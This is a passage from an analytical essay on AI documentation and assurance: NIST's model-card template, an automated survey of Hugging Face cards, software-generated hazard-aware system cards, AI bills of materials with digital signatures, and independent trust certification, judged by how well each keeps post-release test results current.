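Amironesei and Dunietz kept the base template flexible because it has to work for every kind of model, organisation and country. They give the example of a privacy policy, which matters for medical data but hardly at all for pictures of stars. Many people who advised NIST, especially those from industry, also expected a common format to save time and effort, and a long list of compulsory fields would reduce those savings.

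A good reason not to require post-deployment reports from everyone is that some developers may have no results to report. A student who uploads a model to Hugging Face may never find out who uses it or how well it works for them. If required to report results, the student would either leave the fields empty or invent numbers.

But the draft already has a way to avoid this problem, because it requires or recommends many of its fields only under a stated condition. For instance, if a provider plans to deploy and operate a model, the default profile recommends describing how the model will be retired. Applying the same condition to post-deployment reports would exempt the student and cover a company that runs its own chatbot, without removing any flexibility that developers need.

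A health ministry could go further by writing its own profile for tuberculosis classifiers. The profile could require a post-deployment report once a classifier has been in use for a year, based on a test that uses laboratory cultures as labels and includes at least 316 ill patients. This requirement would set a date for retesting within NIST's format. The maker could still choose to conform only to the default profile, so the ministry would also have to persuade hospitals to buy only classifiers that meet the stricter one.

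### Updating the questions from a million and a half cards

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) worry that a template itself goes out of date while a standards committee is still discussing it. They propose regularly comparing the template with the cards that developers publish, and letting people revise it where the two differ.

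They tried this on Hugging Face in December 2025 by comparing the headings and words in almost 1.6 million model cards with NIST's 2025 outline. The site had about 2.3 million models at the time, a third of which had no card. Downloading the cards took 18 days and counting the words took 32 hours of computing on a laptop, so NIST could easily repeat the exercise every few months.

The results are less useful than they appear because counting words doesn't separate common practice from template text left in blank cards. "Information", "needed" and "optional" are among the most frequent words in the cards, probably because Hugging Face's blank template puts "More Information Needed" under each unanswered question.

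Bajcsy and Keyrouz also list 28 words from the outline that they found in no card, including "reliability", "benchmarks" and "number". Of these words, 25 contain the letter b, so "reliability" is much more likely to be missing because of a fault in the text processing than because, as they suggest, it is an open research problem.

They also tested whether models with cards closer to NIST's outline get more downloads. The correlation was weak in two mixed samples (0.31 and 0.33) and absent among the most popular models (−0.04). One of the mixed samples had only 16 cards, too few to rule out chance.

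Even with better text processing, this method would not add new test results to any record, because it updates only the template's fields. It may also discourage reassessment, because if few developers publish results from after release, a template based on common practice will have no field for them. Bajcsy and Keyrouz keep a person in charge of each revision, who could add the field anyway. They leave automatic updates of old cards to future work.

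### System cards that software writes

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card that software generates automatically. The card covers the whole system: the models in a product, the filters around them, the data flows, the known hazards and the fixes. Its designers work at Red Hat, which sells open-source software, and borrow from the way programmers track security flaws.

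Engineers build a new release through a series of automated steps. Under the proposal, a program collects the model's version, test results, filter settings and list of hazards from the company's records during these steps. It checks that the required entries are present, signs the card and publishes it with the release. If the steps include a test, the program adds the new result to the card automatically, so a developer that retests a model would not have to remember to update the published figure.

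Customers' software could also read the cards. A hospital could automatically block an update whose card lists a hazard without a fix. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that compliance staff use the cards to find outdated entries. Customers could easily add a rule that rejects any card whose latest accuracy test is more than a year old.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues have written demonstration code that combines a data file with a template to produce a web page. They report no trial with a real product, but they describe an invented case in which a health chatbot gives dangerous advice when users mention celebrity wellness trends. A rise in complaints alerts the company. Its staff give the hazard a number, adjust a filter and the chatbot's instructions, and publish version 1.3 of the card.

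In this example, the card is current but contains no reassessment. Version 1.3 describes the hazard and the fix, but doesn't include how often the trick worked before the fix or works now. The full incident report is behind an internal link. An earlier entry in the card's history states that engineers adjusted the model's parameters to make the chatbot faster and that "no safety components were affected", but includes no test result to support this. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o in April 2025 had also looked harmless individually.

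The main objection to such cards is the work of keeping them up to date. Sidhpurwala and colleagues answer that automation will do most of this work. That is convincing for facts already stored on a computer, such as version numbers, but not for results that require lab work, such as growing bacteria from a patient's sputum. The automated steps also run only when engineers build a release, so they would not run if an unchanged classifier were moved to a screening van. Someone would have to notice the problem first, as the staff did in the chatbot example.

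Companies may also fear that such cards will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing hazards in general terms and sharing the exact attack methods only with trusted people. The same data could produce one card for staff and another for the public. This is practical, but it also makes it very easy to leave a bad result out of the public card.

### Bills of materials and digital signatures

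An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose linking one to each system card to show which models and versions the product contains and where their data came from.

A bill of materials contains no test results, but people can use it to see which results need checking. Suppose a hospital uses 40 AI products and learns that the maker of a language model has replaced it. If the hospital has a bill of materials for each product, it can search for the model's name, find the six products that contain it, and test those again. Otherwise it would have to ask 40 suppliers whether their products use the model.

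This works only if a changed model gets a new name or number. A list that gave only "GPT-4o" would have stayed the same each time OpenAI updated that model. Even a precise list doesn't show how the parts behave together.

Someone could also alter a record, and a digital signature makes this detectable. The developer's software calculates a short code from the file and encrypts it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether anything in it has changed since. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or tested a product, for example that version 1.0 caught 90 of 100 ill patients on March 3, 2026. The default NIST profile has an optional field for a model's signature, which would help a hospital confirm that it is running the version in the document.

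If the bias audits that New York employers overwrote had been signed, a job applicant who had saved a copy could prove what the original contained.

But a signature doesn't make a result true, since a developer can validly sign a figure from a badly designed test. It also doesn't keep the result current, since a figure of 90% signed in 2026 will pass the same check in 2036. An expiry date would help, like the one on the certificates that browsers use to check websites. Once a signed result expired, the hospital's software could show a warning until the developer signed a newer one. The developer might sign the old figure again, so the statement would also need to include the test date.

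Sidhpurwala and colleagues include both techniques in their automated card. They report no trial that shows whether either leads developers to test more often.

### Independent certification and trust labels

All the proposals above leave the developer in charge of the result. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that an outside body with no ties to the AI industry assess products in use and award a public certificate with several levels. To reach the higher levels, a company would have to show that its product both avoids harm and benefits people.

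Their argument for a trust label is mainly economic. Buyers can't tell a carefully tested product from one that only comes with the same promises, so they won't pay more for it. A company that publishes its weaknesses also gives material to competitors and to people who want to sue, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids both risks. A trust label would reward the careful company without requiring customers to read a long technical document.

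This could give makers a reason to pay for retesting after a sale, if they would otherwise lose a label that helps them win other customers.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten existing instruments, from laws to corporate toolkits, as strong, partial or absent on several criteria. The ratings are their own judgement, but they reveal an awkward split:

| Instrument | Covers the whole life of a system | Gives buyers a usable signal |
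|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Strong | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Strong | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong |

None of the ten is strong on both. The Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label is the only one they consider a recognised mark for consumers, but it is weaker on what happens after release.

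A label can also stay the same while performance changes a lot. Suppose the second-highest level requires a sensitivity of at least 80%. A classifier could fall from 90% to 81% and keep that label, even though the share of ill people it misses would nearly double, from 10% to 19%. Papakonstantinou and colleagues take the LEED certificate for green buildings as a model, because a building can earn one of four levels without a perfect score on any criterion. In an AI certificate designed that way, good marks for privacy could make up for declining accuracy. The certifier could reveal such declines by publishing the measurements with the label.

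Papakonstantinou and colleagues want assessment to continue while a product is in use, but they don't say how often it should be tested or how large a decline would make it lose its label. Their paper argues for certification but doesn't test a scheme. Some evidence may come from Connecticut, where a law signed in June 2026 sets up a pilot. Independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance goals.

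Papakonstantinou and colleagues respond to the objection that companies don't have the measurements certifiers would need. They say the leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could check and put into a common form. This is a fair reply for tests before release, but it is much less convincing for results in use, because correct answers are often scarce after release. An independent certifier would need the same 316 ill patients as the maker, and somebody would have to pay to find them.

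Others object that elected governments should set the rules. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see certification as an addition to the law that can start while legislators are still debating. The postponement of the EU rules lends some support to their view.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think the most practical objection is that buyers may not care about certificates. Many choose software for its price, speed or brand. They therefore want certificates to become part of purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data, which spread because large customers refused to buy without it.

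The comparison with SOC 2 is encouraging only for some products. A company that buys insecure software may lose its own data, so it has strong reason to demand an audit. A hospital has some reason to worry about a model that misses sepsis in its patients. But when a hiring tool starts to reject qualified women, the harm falls mostly on applicants the employer never meets, so the employer may see no reason to pay more for a tool with a current certificate.
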